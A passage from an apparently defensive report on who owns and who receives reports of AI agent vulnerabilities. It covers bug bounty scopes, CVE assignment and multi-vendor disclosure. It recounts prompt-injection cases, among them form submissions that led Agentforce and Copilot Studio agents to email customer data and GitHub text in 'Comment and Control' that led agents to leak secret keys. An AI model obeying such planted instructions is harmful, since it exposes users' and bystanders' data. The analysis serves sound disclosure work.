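The exception makes sense because, when an agent chooses its own steps over a long task, its behaviour depends on both the platform's planning software and the limits the developer sets. Neither company controls the result alone, and making only one of them responsible could leave the other with no reason to improve its part. CoSAI also keeps the deploying organisation accountable for setting the agent's boundaries and deciding when a person must step in.

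Still, parties that share a duty need some way to settle disagreements. CoSAI advises organisations to demand contract clauses on accountability from platform makers at L5, but gives no such advice specifically for L4. The travel firm's agent is probably at L4, since it answers mail by itself and staff see only the cases it cannot handle. If a clerk approved every message, the agent would be at L2 and the application developer alone would answer for its behaviour. The firm classifies its own agent, and a supplier that would benefit from a lower level could dispute the classification after an incident.

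For agents at the higher levels, L4 and L5, CoSAI requires regular reviews of permissions, full logs of actions, and a test of the emergency stop every month or after each deployment. This evidence is more useful to a deployer than the division of blame. Regular reviews might have caught the excess access in the Australian Signals Directorate's purchasing case before an attacker used it.

### Bystanders and consequences

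None of CoSAI's eight roles describes the 60 relatives. The omission is easy to defend because the framework divides up work, and people who control no part of a system have no work to do.

CoSAI's table of duties does not record to whom each duty is owed. It gives users a duty to report anything odd they notice, but a relative who learned of the leak from a fraudulent loan application would have no defined place in the process. A careful firm could still protect the relatives under the existing framework, which makes the deploying organisation responsible for classifying data and planning for incidents. The firm would have to classify the passport details as belonging to people without accounts and include those people in its incident plan. Adding a column for the people harmed by each failure, taken from a harm inventory, would make these steps much harder to forget.

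CoSAI says its framework sets no consequences for a party that fails in its duty, and leaves penalties, liability and the obligation to repair to law, contracts and company policy. An industry coalition has no power to fine anyone, and laws differ between countries, so a framework that assigned liability would soon be wrong in some of them. Competing vendors may also find it easier to agree on a division of duties if it doesn't also determine who pays.

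This choice disadvantages parties with little bargaining power. CoSAI's implementation plan has organisations spend 30 days on assessment, then put responsibility tables into their vendor contracts in the first month of a 90-day phase. A bank may manage that, but a small travel firm is unlikely to persuade a large model vendor to change its standard terms. CoSAI's model governance committee has one sponsor and a lead for each of the five layers, so it would need six people if nobody held two posts. A small firm could more realistically ask each supplier, before buying, what the supplier will do if its part fails, and by when.

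Contracts also don't cover people who haven't signed them. CoSAI cites a Canadian ruling that made Air Canada pay a passenger $812.02 after its chatbot contradicted the airline's bereavement fare policy. That passenger was the airline's customer and knew what the chatbot had promised, but the 60 relatives haven't signed a contract, so their protection depends on the law.

### The Salesforce dispute

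Critics say vendors use these divisions to turn away reports of flaws. PointGuard AI calls this "responsibility deflection," citing Anthropic's response on MCP and a dispute over Salesforce's Agentforce, a product for building agents that work with customer records. It credits the security news outlet Dark Reading with reporting the Salesforce case.

The dispute began when Capsule Security published findings about Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio in April 2026. In both attacks, an outsider submitted a form containing planted instructions, and an agent that later read the form emailed customer data to the outsider. In the Agentforce demonstration, one form was enough to extract many customer records.

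CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that Microsoft and Salesforce classified the problem differently. Microsoft treated it as a vulnerability in its own product, with a severity score of 7.5, and fixed it without requiring customers to do anything. Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection but called the way data got out "configuration-specific" and pointed to an optional control that requires a person to approve the agent's actions. Capsule replied that manual approval undermines the purpose of an autonomous agent and that the real problem was insecure defaults.

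Salesforce had a reasonable case. It cannot know which of its customers want an agent to email outsiders without approval, and it had given them a control to prevent such emails. The cloud model would make the customer responsible for that setting, as it does for the retailer's public folder. Microsoft's shared-responsibility model for AI also allows a provider to offer an optional security control.

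The comparison with the retailer is imperfect because the retailer's employee made the folder public by changing a setting, whereas an Agentforce customer could be exposed by leaving an optional control off. It is fair to hold a customer responsible for a risky choice it knew it was making. But when the risky option is the default, many customers will not have made a choice at all, and only the vendor can protect all of them at once.

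Salesforce later said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and had turned on human confirmation by default for actions involving email, according to Claw Times, which cites VentureBeat. The change shows that Salesforce could reduce the risk for customers who had never heard of the dispute. It doesn't prove that the original label was wrong, since a company can improve a default without admitting a flaw.

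Capsule's objection to human approval also goes too far. The travel firm's clerk would have little to check if the agent could send routine messages by itself. Salesforce's new default covers only email actions, so the agent can still do other work freely. Anthropic gives a better reason for caution: users who see too many approval requests sometimes stop paying attention to them.

Salesforce had responded differently to an earlier Agentforce flaw called ForcedLeak. The security company Noma found that text planted in a web form could make an agent send customer data to an address on Salesforce's approved list. One domain on the list had expired, so anyone could buy it (Çelebi, 2025, *Salesforce Agentforce hit by Noma “ForcedLeak” exploit*). Salesforce enforced a list of trusted addresses and secured the expired domain again (Infosecurity Magazine, *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce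 Exposed*).

An expired domain on a vendor's own list is a flaw in one component, and the vendor is clearly responsible for fixing it. The flaw that Capsule reported lay more in the combination of a public form, customer records and permission to send email. Two cases from one company cannot establish a pattern, but they suggest that vendors are more likely to resist reports about combinations. Such a report will be harder to dismiss if it identifies the default that made the combination likely and the change that would protect every customer.

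A vendor that accepts responsibility can still fail to fix a flaw completely. Microsoft patched the Copilot Studio flaw on 15 January 2026, but Claw Times reports that Capsule found the patch did not fully prevent data from leaving. CSO Online reports that data left even when Microsoft's safety mechanisms had flagged the behaviour as suspicious.

PointGuard AI and Capsule both sell protection for agents, so they benefit from portraying vendors' safeguards as inadequate. But their complaint about defaults has a precedent in the cloud industry. PointGuard AI notes that in 2021 Google Cloud introduced "shared fate", under which a provider defines its own duties and also helps customers stay secure through better defaults and tools. A mail tool that blocked unfamiliar recipients by default would help the travel firm more than a table listing recipients as the firm's responsibility.

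### What developers at IBM said

Agent developers also report confusion about who must act. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams who had all worked on the risks of agents that people use directly. The developers described their products, ranked risks and mapped the causes and consequences of one risk their team had tried to reduce.

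Eight of the 35 said it was unclear who is accountable for an agent's actions. One worked on an agent that combined parts from several teams, so it was hard to tell who was responsible when an action failed. Others disagreed about how much responsibility the user bears. One developer regarded the agent as "just a tool for the office worker" and thought the worker was to blame if it worked badly, while another said a company would not want to fire an employee for an agent's mistake.

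More of them, 15 of the 35, described having limited responsibility for risks that came from other teams' components or that they considered outside their own job. One said that if the agent still failed after they had made it as reproducible as possible, the failure was "basically the organization's responsibility". The organisation may then pass the problem to its head of security. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) warns that security chiefs could be blamed for incidents they cannot prevent, and reports experts' view that security chiefs must have authority that matches their accountability.

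The figures do not show how common these problems are across the industry, because all the participants worked for one company and Lee and colleagues counted only those who raised a subject in conversation. More than eight might have agreed that accountability was unclear if asked directly. The experts on the Delphi panel were more definite, giving developers of general-purpose models high responsibility for most AI risks, but a product team could not tell from that rating who should make a particular repair.

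The findings are more telling because they come from IBM, which had an AI ethics board and software for AI governance, although the researchers did not assess how well either covered agents. IBM's teams also answer to the same management, which can settle their disputes. The travel firm, the agent maker and the mail service have no common manager, so they would probably find it harder to agree.

Naming an owner would not remove the other obstacles the developers described. Twenty-two said that reducing risks added to engineering costs, 12 described a trade-off with the agent's performance, and nine mentioned time pressure. A team that is accountable for a flaw but has no time to fix it may leave it in place as long as a team that denies owning it.

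One participant's agent depended on another team's tool, whose code introduced a vulnerability. Everyone knew which team owned the code, but fixing it was "not a priority for them". The participant's team could not change the tool, so it looked for workarounds in its own part of the system.

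## Choosing who should receive the report

The IBM developers at least knew which team owned the vulnerable code. An outside researcher who finds a flaw in the travel firm's agent may not know which companies supplied its parts or which of them would accept a report. Sending the same message to all of them spreads knowledge of an unfixed flaw, and each company may assume another will deal with it.

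### The order of recipients

A finder can work down this list and skip any line that does not apply:

1. whoever can stop harm that is happening now;
2. whoever can repair the flaw for everyone who uses the product;
3. any other party that has to change something;
4. a neutral coordinator, if the parties dispute who owns the flaw or nobody answers.

These are priorities, not a timetable, and the first two messages can go out the same afternoon.

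The deployer can usually stop ongoing harm fastest, because it controls the agent's permissions and credentials. But a small deployer may have no security staff, may mistake the finder for an extortionist, or may delete the logs while trying to help. A deployer also has little reason to warn others once its own agent is safe. If a flaw affects thousands of deployers, the finder can't contact them all, so the report should go straight to the company that makes the product. With EchoLeak, one report was enough because Microsoft ran every part of Copilot that needed to change.

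A lasting fix protects far more people, but it takes longer, and the finder may report the flaw to the wrong company. The maker may also reject the report, as Anthropic did with OX Security's, or ask the finder to keep the flaw secret while deployers remain vulnerable.

Anyone else should receive the report only if the finder can name a change that party should make, because each added recipient makes an early leak more likely. If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of letting the details out early, the chance of at least one leak is about 8% with four recipients and 64% with 50.

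*AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a different approach, a five-stage OpenAI plan in which a project's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. That makes sense when one group clearly owns the code and knows who depends on it, but there is no such group for the travel firm's leak.

Recipients are also short of time. In October 2026 Google temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its open-source reward programme. *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (Keverenge, 2026) attributes the pause to a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid. *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Apple had capped open reports in August. GitHub (2026) now limits researchers without a track record to four initial submissions, so a newcomer who reports a flaw that someone else must fix uses up one of the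 four.

A coordinator, such as a national incident-response team, passes reports between finders and vendors. It can approach companies that ignore a stranger, but it needs time to understand the case and usually cannot order a repair, and one more party then knows about the flaw. A finder should normally try the vendors first. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days, so two weeks of silence after a reminder would be a fair reason to stop waiting, though even two days may be too long if data is leaking now.

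### What four companies accept

Many companies run *bug bounty programmes*, which pay outsiders for reports of flaws. Each programme's rules determine who reads a report and who pays for it.

Google launched a separate programme for its AI products in October 2025. Whether a report qualifies depends mainly on what happens to the victim. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, qualifying attacks include those that modify a victim's account or data, or leak sensitive information without the user's approval. Google excludes prompt injections and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) when they affect only what the model writes, and takes those reports through the product itself. But a prompt injection that the victim cannot see qualifies if it changes the victim's account, according to heise's *Google*.

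For its leading products, Google pays up to $20,000 for a flaw that lets an attacker change a victim's account or data, and up to $15,000 for one that leaks sensitive data. The travel firm's customers might consider the leak worse, since the firm can correct an altered booking but can't make a leaked passport number private again. The 60 relatives have no accounts, so whoever reports the flaw would have to describe their details as data held in someone else's account.

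OpenAI (2026) introduced its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March. It covers third-party text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it take a harmful action or leak the user's sensitive information, if the attack works at least 50% of the time. The products covered include ChatGPT Agent and OpenAI's browser. Flaws in connectors and MCP integrations also qualify if an attacker could use them to cause material harm, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks. Its safety and security teams can pass reports between their two programmes, so a finder who picks the wrong one doesn't have to start again.

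The top reward for safety reports was $7,500 in March. It may have changed in November, when OpenAI raised its bounties to as much as $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

The 50% threshold helps engineers, who have to reproduce an attack to tell whether a fix has worked, but it is a poor measure of danger. An attack that works one time in ten falls short of the threshold, yet an outsider who sends 20 messages has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. A short test can also mislead. If an attack works half the time, ten attempts will produce fewer than five successes about 38% of the time. A finder whose attack has a success rate near the threshold should run more attempts and report both the successes and the total, such as 23 successes in 40 attempts. OpenAI also considers other flaws case by case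 if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy, so a report of a less reliable attack may still be accepted.

Anthropic's bug bounty rules of 7 May 2026 focus on the company's code and infrastructure and do not mention prompt injection. They exclude problems with "model content and responses", including jailbreaks and hallucinations, though Anthropic accepts reports of these by email. Someone who finds a prompt injection therefore has to decide whether the problem is in the model's response or in the software that acted on it. The flaws that Tenable and Microsoft reported in the Claude Code GitHub Action were in the software, and Anthropic fixed both. Anthropic has a separate model-safety bounty, but it covers only jailbreaks of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters against harmful content.

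Anthropic also pays little for tracing a flaw to another company. If it coordinates a third party's fix, it may choose to pay the finder $100. GitHub's public programme pays $10,000 for a critical flaw in its own products. A researcher who wants to be paid therefore has good reason to present a combination flaw as one company's mistake.

GitHub is a tool provider as well as a code host. Its MCP server lets agents reach code and issues with the user's credentials. GitHub accepts a report about this server if the finder shows that it returns data or takes an action that the user's access token should not allow. If text in an issue leads a model to misuse access that the token does allow, GitHub treats that as prompt injection. Under its general rule on prompt injection, GitHub accepts cases with a concrete impact, such as data exposed across repositories, so a finder could argue that a leak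 through the MCP server qualifies. But the MCP rule is narrower, and GitHub could reasonably cite it instead.

GitHub's rule for its own coding agent is easier to defend. An issue written by a stranger may steer that agent, but GitHub confines it to one repository and accepts reports that show it escaping. The MCP server has no such boundary and can reach whatever the user can, so the agent maker or the deployer has to provide one.

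| Programme | What qualifies | What does not | The travel firm's leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI programme | Changes to a victim's account or data, and leaks of sensitive data | Jailbreaks and faulty answers | Probably outside, since the agent is not a Google product |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Third-party text that hijacks a victim's agent at least half the time | Jailbreaks | Unclear, since the agents OpenAI names are its own |
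| Anthropic's bug bounty | Flaws in Anthropic's code and infrastructure | Model content and responses | Outside, unless Anthropic's own software made the leak possible |
| GitHub's rules for its MCP server | Data or actions beyond what the user's token allows | A model misusing access that the token allows | Outside, if the mail service applied the same rule |

These programmes may not cover a serious leak if every component stays within its permissions. The model vendor can describe the injection as a model response, and the mail service can say that the access used a valid credential. The reporter is then left with the agent maker and the travel firm, which may have no programme.

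### What 264 AI vendors' policies cover

Even companies that specialise in AI often have no programme. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the vulnerability disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Its title comes from Google's rules on abuse, which distinguish a loophole that needs a fix from a risk that comes with a useful feature and needs safeguards. The mail tool's ability to write to anyone is of the second kind.

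The team took its vendors from product lists published by the market research firm Gartner. It looked for each vendor's reporting policy in websites' security contact files, on bug bounty platforms and through web searches, and found 168 documents. The researchers sorted the text by subject, such as scope and legal protection, and coded the passages about AI. Two of them independently coded the same 100 passages and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement).

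| Approach to AI flaws | Vendors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses them and explains where they belong | 46 | 17% |
| Has a reporting channel but leaves them unmentioned | 115 | 44% |
| Excludes them or has no reporting channel | 103 | 39% |

Of the 103 vendors that Piao and colleagues call "restrictive", only seven expressly refuse reports about AI. The other 96 have no channel for reports of any kind, so the label makes most of the vendors sound more hostile than they are. A finder can respect a refusal and go elsewhere, but has nobody to ask at the 96. A few of them may have a contact address that the researchers missed, though a finder would probably miss it too.

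A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws may still fix them. The policy of Cursor, the code editor, doesn't mention them, but the company has patched one that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. Of the 46 vendors that do address AI flaws, nine encourage reports and explain their rules in detail, 29 add AI to their existing lists, and eight send AI problems to a separate channel that pays nothing. The study put OpenAI among those eight, but its evidence ended in August 2025, before the Safety Bug Bounty existed. Because policies change, finders should check the current rules before each report.

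How a finder describes a flaw seems to affect whether the report is accepted. Among the policies that mention AI, nine accept unauthorised access to data and none excludes it. Ten accept prompt injection and four exclude it, while three accept jailbreaks and eight exclude them. A report titled "stranger can obtain customers' passport details" is therefore more likely to be accepted than one titled "prompt injection in email agent", even if the rest of the text is identical. The study compared written policies and did not track actual reports, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

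Travel companies differ in how they treat reports of AI flaws. Tripadvisor declares attacks on its AI systems ineligible. Priceline reviews reports case by case and pays for flaws that someone can exploit "in a meaningful way". Skyscanner encourages AI reports and supplies a sample query for testing bias. Piao and colleagues would not have included the invented travel firm in their study, because they left out companies that only install a chatbot on their website. Their preliminary look at smaller vendors using off-the-shelf AI suggests that these vendors have not yet adopted policies on AI flaws.

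Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on another company's model either forward relevant reports to the model provider or publish which AI services they use and where to report flaws in them. Forwarding is better for the person who found the flaw, who may be unable to find out which model a product runs on. But it depends on someone at the application company recognising that the problem is in the provider's model.

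*Abuse risks are often inherent to product features*, a follow-up poster by Piao, Li and Woods (2026), reports the same shares for the same 264 vendors and lists the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium as the venue for the full paper. It contains no new survey, so it does not independently confirm those shares.

### What each recipient needs to know

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) asks for the type and severity of the flaw, its location, steps to reproduce it, supporting evidence, the possible impact on Anthropic's systems, and any suggested fix. In a post from May 2026, GitHub asks for a short summary, steps with evidence, and a statement of what an attacker can achieve. Neither company asks who else has received the report, or who outside its own systems could be hurt. If a flaw affects several parties, the finder has to add that information.

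Each report should cover four points:

- **The affected component and its version.** A hosted service may have no version number, in which case the date and time of the test will do.
- **Who is harmed.** This should include bystanders, with numbers if the finder has them.
- **Which other parties know.** The recipient can then contact them, and cannot assume that someone else has the matter in hand.
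- **The change requested of this recipient.** OpenAI reserves its top safety reward for reports with clear recommendations, and a specific request is also harder to pass to someone else.

The finder should tailor the report to each recipient. The travel firm can withdraw a permission and the mail service can add a setting without seeing the planted text. If only the model vendor and the agent maker receive that text, two companies hold a working attack instead of four, and the chance of an early leak falls from 8% to 4%, assuming as before that each company has a 2% chance of leaking it. No one should receive real passport numbers. The finder can demonstrate the flaw with invented records in accounts they control, and Anthropic's rules forbid finders from keeping any data they collect.

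Reporting a flaw to several companies can conflict with the rules of one of them. Anthropic asks finders not to reveal a flaw's existence or details to any third party until it gives written permission. It also lets them report similar flaws in other organisations' services, and its disclosure policy asks them to send a separate report to each affected organisation. These rules work well when the same mistake occurs in two products, but they are less clear for a combination flaw, because describing the mail service's part may reveal Anthropic's.

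A finder can reduce the conflict by limiting each report to the recipient's own component and asking Anthropic for approval to say more. If people are being harmed now, the finder should mark the request urgent. Saying more without approval could forfeit Anthropic's promise not to take legal action, which depends on the finder following its policy. But if approval is slow, the finder may have to choose between breaking the policy and letting the harm continue, since the deployer may be the only party able to stop it that day. The most defensible course is probably to warn the deployer about its own permissions without describing anything inside Anthropic's product.

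GitHub requires reports to include a working demonstration, and OpenAI requires anyone testing MCP risks to obey the terms of every third party involved. A finder may therefore be unable to test the whole chain without permission from a company that does not yet know there is a problem. It is better to test the parts separately and state which link remains unproved.

### Routing the travel firm's report

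Suppose a researcher discovers the travel firm's flaw soon after the leak, while the agent can still send mail to anyone. The researcher does not know who supplies the agent's parts, so they have to ask in their message to the firm.

| Recipient | Component to identify | Request | Send the planted text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel firm, the same day | The agent's permission to send mail, with the time of the test | Withdraw the permission, keep the logs, search the exposed files for everyone named in them, and identify the suppliers | No |
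| Agent maker, once the firm has named it | The agent software and its version | Hold messages containing passport data until a person approves them, in every installation | Yes |
| Mail service | The connector and its version | Let clients restrict recipients, preferably by default | No |
| Model vendor | The exact model, with the number of successes and attempts | Use the example in training and testing | Yes |

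The cloud host and the protocol steward do not receive the report, because neither has anything to change. The researcher should not contact the 60 relatives either. To find them, the researcher would have to go through the passport files, which the firm already has.

In the first message, the researcher can say only that customers and the people on their bookings are at risk. Once the firm has counted 340 customers and 60 relatives, the reports to the suppliers should include those figures. The firm may do better to send these reports itself, since a paying customer with a support contract will often get an answer sooner than a stranger. It should then copy in the researcher, who can answer technical questions and will notice if a supplier stops replying.

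The model vendor comes last, even though the planted text worked on its model, because it cannot block this route of attack. If asked to "fix prompt injection", the vendor could truthfully reply that nobody knows how.

### How misrouted reports come back

A vendor tends to close a report that should have gone to someone else or is badly described, classing it as out of scope, model behaviour or customer configuration.

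*Out of scope* may mean only that another company handles the product. GitHub, for example, sends reports about the Copilot Chat extension in Microsoft's code editor to Microsoft, which owns and maintains the extension. The finder loses a few days but learns where to send the report. Tripadvisor doesn't tell finders where else to send the reports it excludes. If an attack on its AI exposed customer data, a finder could ask whether the company would consider the leak under its ordinary security rules, and turn to a coordinator if it wouldn't.

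The label *model behaviour* is usually partly true. Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI's argument that model problems are not flaws a company can fix "directly", and Skyscanner's remark that some reported issues are acceptable behaviour for a language model. Disputing this won't help the finder. A more useful report leaves out the model and says that the software sent 400 people's passport details to an unknown address without any check. An engineer can fix that kind of problem, as Anthropic's engineers did in Claude Code.

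*Customer configuration* is sometimes the correct answer. Claude Code has a mode that accepts file edits automatically, and Anthropic holds users who choose to turn it on responsible if other software then runs the edited files. GitHub applies similar reasoning to prompt injection through content that a user gave to an AI tool, because "the user decided to trust that content". This reasoning is fair when a developer downloads a stranger's project and asks an assistant to study it. It fits the travel firm badly, because the firm's agent opens every incoming email and nobody there decided to trust the outsider's message.

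A finder who disagrees with this label can point to a risky default, as in the Salesforce dispute, and say whether the customer received a warning. Objecting can work, as it did for Tenable, but it carries some risk. GitHub warns that reports it closes as "Not Applicable" may lower a researcher's standing on HackerOne, so a newcomer may prefer not to contest a wrong decision.

In the travel case, the agent maker might reply that the mail service should restrict recipients, while the mail service might reply that the agent maker should check what its agent sends. Both have a point, and neither has to change anything. The researcher should keep both replies and send them to the coordinator with the original report. The firm's own agent is safe by then, but other firms that use the same agent and mail service are still exposed.

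## Coordinating several vendors, identifiers and public notice

Once the agent maker, the mail service and the model vendor have all received a report of the travel firm's flaw, they have to agree on when to release their fixes and when to tell the public. Keeping the flaw secret gives them time to fix it, but other firms that use the same agent and mail tool remain exposed without knowing it.

Software companies faced this problem long before AI agents existed, and the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated such cases for decades. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the process as a loop in which whoever knows of a flaw keeps deciding what to do about it and whom to tell next, until there is nothing left to do and no one left to tell. FIRST, which also maintains CVSS, covers cases with more than one vendor in its *Guidelines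 and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020).

### Agreeing on a lead and a date

A case with several vendors needs a coordinator to track who knows about the flaw, pass on technical questions and propose a publication date. FIRST's guidance allows several coordinators but recommends naming one as the lead, according to PortSwigger's *Best practice playbook expanded to include clear comms, safe harbor clauses*. In a simple case, the finder or one of the vendors can coordinate. The vendor with the slowest repair is a poor choice because it gains most from delay.

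The participants then agree on an *embargo*, a period when everyone who knows about the flaw keeps quiet. Choosing its length is difficult because, as CERT/CC points out, organisations have different priorities and development schedules. Customers of the fastest vendor may wait months for a repair that already exists if the embargo lasts until the slowest vendor finishes, but ending it with the first repair lets attackers learn of the flaw while the other products are still vulnerable.

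Vendors' policies can also conflict, as CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes. For example, one vendor may always publish after 45 days while another demands silence until it gives permission. No date is certain to satisfy both, so the lead should compare the policies before anyone shares details of another company's product.

A vendor that finishes early can repair a hosted service without telling anyone. Software that customers install themselves is harder to repair quietly, because customers need a reason to update and attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. The early vendor should normally publish a notice that covers only its own product. If even that would reveal an unrepaired flaw in another vendor's product, the lead has to ask whether deployers of that product can protect themselves in the meantime, for instance by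 switching off a tool. If they can, there is little reason to hold the repair back.

Sometimes a participant publishes too soon, or the details leak. HackerOne's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure*, a summary of FIRST's document, lists a quick response to early disclosure among its six guiding concepts. Once the details are public, the embargo no longer protects anyone, so every vendor should publish what deployers can do to protect themselves, even if its own fix is weeks away. Vendors can do this within hours if they drafted the notice when the embargo began.

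A second finder may report the same flaw during the embargo. That person has not agreed to keep it secret, so the lead should invite them to join the agreement. Their report is also a reason to bring the disclosure date forward, because if two people have found the flaw independently, an attacker could find it too.

When a participant stops replying, CERT/CC recommends giving them the benefit of the doubt and trying again, since they have often just turned to something else. If they still don't reply, or if nobody can list all the affected products, the lead should bring in an outside coordinator. FIRST considers a coordinator's analysis particularly useful when parties disagree, as the agent maker and the mail service might.

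### Who may assign a CVE number

A public notice is easier to act on if the flaw has a CVE number, because deployers and their scanning software can use the number to check for affected versions. Organisations authorised to assign these numbers are called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). There were 502 at the end of March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. They include software vendors, research groups, national response teams and bug bounty companies.

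The current rules are the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in effect since 25 August. Each CNA has a defined scope, and a vendor's scope usually consists of its own products. The CNA with the most appropriate scope gets the first chance to assign a number, so a vendor often decides first whether its own flaw deserves one. Others can still act if it declines:

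| Situation | What happens next |
|---|---|
| The flaw is public, and the vendor refuses or does not answer within 72 hours | A supervising organisation, called a Root, decides whether a vulnerability exists. If so, it directs another CNA to assign a number, within 72 hours of learning of the refusal |
| The flaw is not yet public, and the vendor accepts that it exists but will not assign a number | A requester that is itself a CNA with suitable scope may assign one, or ask a CNA of last resort to do so |
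| The flaw is not yet public, and the vendor denies that it exists | The requester has to use the CVE Program's dispute process |

MITRE, a US non-profit, is a CNA of last resort. It typically assigns a number when the vendor has no CNA of its own or when someone has successfully disputed a refusal to assign one.

The August revision added a requirement that a CNA offer some way to request a CVE number without accepting terms that would prevent publication. A vendor that offers only a restricted channel loses its right to decide first whether to assign one. This matters for reports made through bug bounties, which often require the reporter to stay silent.

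The rules recommend publishing a flaw and giving it a number, even before a fix exists, if it could cause significant harm or if anyone besides the vendor has to act on it. A CNA that still cannot decide after a good-faith effort should assign the number. A vendor can depart from these recommendations without breaking a mandatory rule.

### One number or several

The number of identifiers depends mainly on whether developers can fix the flaws independently. For a flaw that appears in several products, the CVE Program distinguishes four cases:

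| What the products have in common | Numbers |
|---|---|
| The same faulty code | One, which all the products share |
| A similar mistake in separate code | Normally one for each product |
| Unsafe use of a shared function or standard that has a safe use | One for each product known to be vulnerable |
| A shared function or standard that nobody can use safely | One |

If a CNA is unsure which of the last two cases applies, it should give each product its own number.

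Whether a flaw gets one identifier or several can imply a judgement about who is responsible. The MCP products that OX Security examined received separate identifiers, which fits the view that developers can start local servers safely if they check the input. A single identifier for the official libraries would have implied that no developer could start them safely, even with those checks.

Separate numbers also help deployers, since each record can list the affected versions of one product. But a deployer who sees 11 numbers for one kind of mistake may not realise that other products built on the same libraries could contain it.

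### Hosted services and model behaviour

A CNA may not refuse to assign a CVE number just because the flaw is in a cloud service or an AI system. If every affected product is available only as a hosted service, the CNA adds a special tag to the record. Customers of such a service often have nothing to install, but a CVE number still gives them a reason to ask what happened to their data before the fix. EchoLeak received a number even though Microsoft had already fixed it on its own servers.

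Model behaviour is harder to classify. The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. A model's false statement about history would not qualify, but a flaw that makes an agent send a company's files to a stranger might.

The August rules also clarify that CNAs should not normally treat a bypass of a defence known to be imperfect as a vulnerability, unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. For example, the travel firm's filter stops 95% of planted instructions. A message that gets through because of unusual wording should probably not receive a CVE number, because every new wording would then need its own. But if the filter never examined attachments, a number would make sense because the developer could identify and correct the mistake.

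Insecure defaults generally count as vulnerabilities, particularly when they surprise users or let an attacker exploit the product directly. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) may exempt a default that is consistently well documented and widely known. This exemption is open to dispute for agents, because a vendor can document that its model sometimes follows planted instructions without explaining what an attacker could do with the tools the product enables.

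The CVE Program has also started a trial for large AI companies, described in its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*. The trial covers the many flaws that these companies' models may find in other software. It leaves the ordinary rules in place and does not settle which agent flaws should receive a CVE number.

The trial responds to a backlog. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had used its models to find and report 5,087 vulnerabilities in open-source projects, and it knew of repairs for 629. The findings had received 733 identifiers, of which only 230 were CVE records, so at least 85% had no identifier at all. Most of these flaws have nothing to do with agents, but they take up time that the same maintainers need for agent flaws. A component may therefore have known flaws even if a deployer finds no CVE number for it.

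### Comment and Control

On 15 April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published an attack that worked on agents from three vendors (Guan 2026, *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*). The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks proposed code changes; Google's Gemini CLI Action, which responds to issues; and GitHub's Copilot Agent, which writes code for issues assigned to it. Guan found the problem in Anthropic's product first, then tested the other two with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University.

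All three agents read text that outsiders could post on GitHub. They could also use tools to act in an environment that held the project's secret keys. Planted text led each agent to collect the keys and put them in a comment, a log or a proposed code change, where the attacker could read them. The attack's name plays on "command and control", the outside server that attackers often use to direct a break-in. In this attack, the instructions and the stolen keys both travelled through GitHub.

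The attacks on the Anthropic and Google products could start as soon as an outsider posted something. The attack on Copilot needed a person to assign the issue to the agent, but GitHub's normal page view hid the planted instructions from that person.

Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, reports when Anthropic received the finding and when two of the vendors paid, but gives no dates for the later reports to Google and GitHub.

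| Vendor | Report and first response | Bounty | Change by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reported in October 2025; accepted and rated critical | $100, in November 2025 | Blocked one command and updated the security advice in its documentation |
| Google | Accepted | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the text the model receives |
| GitHub | Closed as a known issue, then reopened when Guan supplied more evidence | $500, in March 2026 | Called it an architectural limitation and said it was looking for ways to restrict access |

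When Guan published, none of the three vendors had assigned a CVE number or issued a public advisory. Anthropic had known of the flaw for about six months. It had raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, and it warned projects in its documentation to use the product only on changes they trusted.

This caused the most trouble for projects that had *pinned* a version, which means telling an automated workflow to keep using one version of a component so that an unexpected update cannot break it. Pinning is a sensible precaution, but a pinned project gets a fix only when somebody decides to move to a newer version. Guan told Lyons that some users were certainly on a vulnerable version, and that without an advisory "those users may never know they are vulnerable". The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* explains that scanners had no CVE number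 to look for and security teams had no notice to track.

Updating would not have fully solved the problem. Anthropic blocked one command, but Guan points out that this left another way to read the same secrets. Guan had not tried a full bypass after the repair, but told SecurityWeek that the method still worked in principle because the agent kept more tools than a reviewer needs. Google's new instructions also left its agent with the same tools. A notice that only named a "fixed" version could therefore have given deployers false confidence. They also needed advice to remove unnecessary tools and secrets, require approval for outside contributions, and replace any key that might already have leaked.

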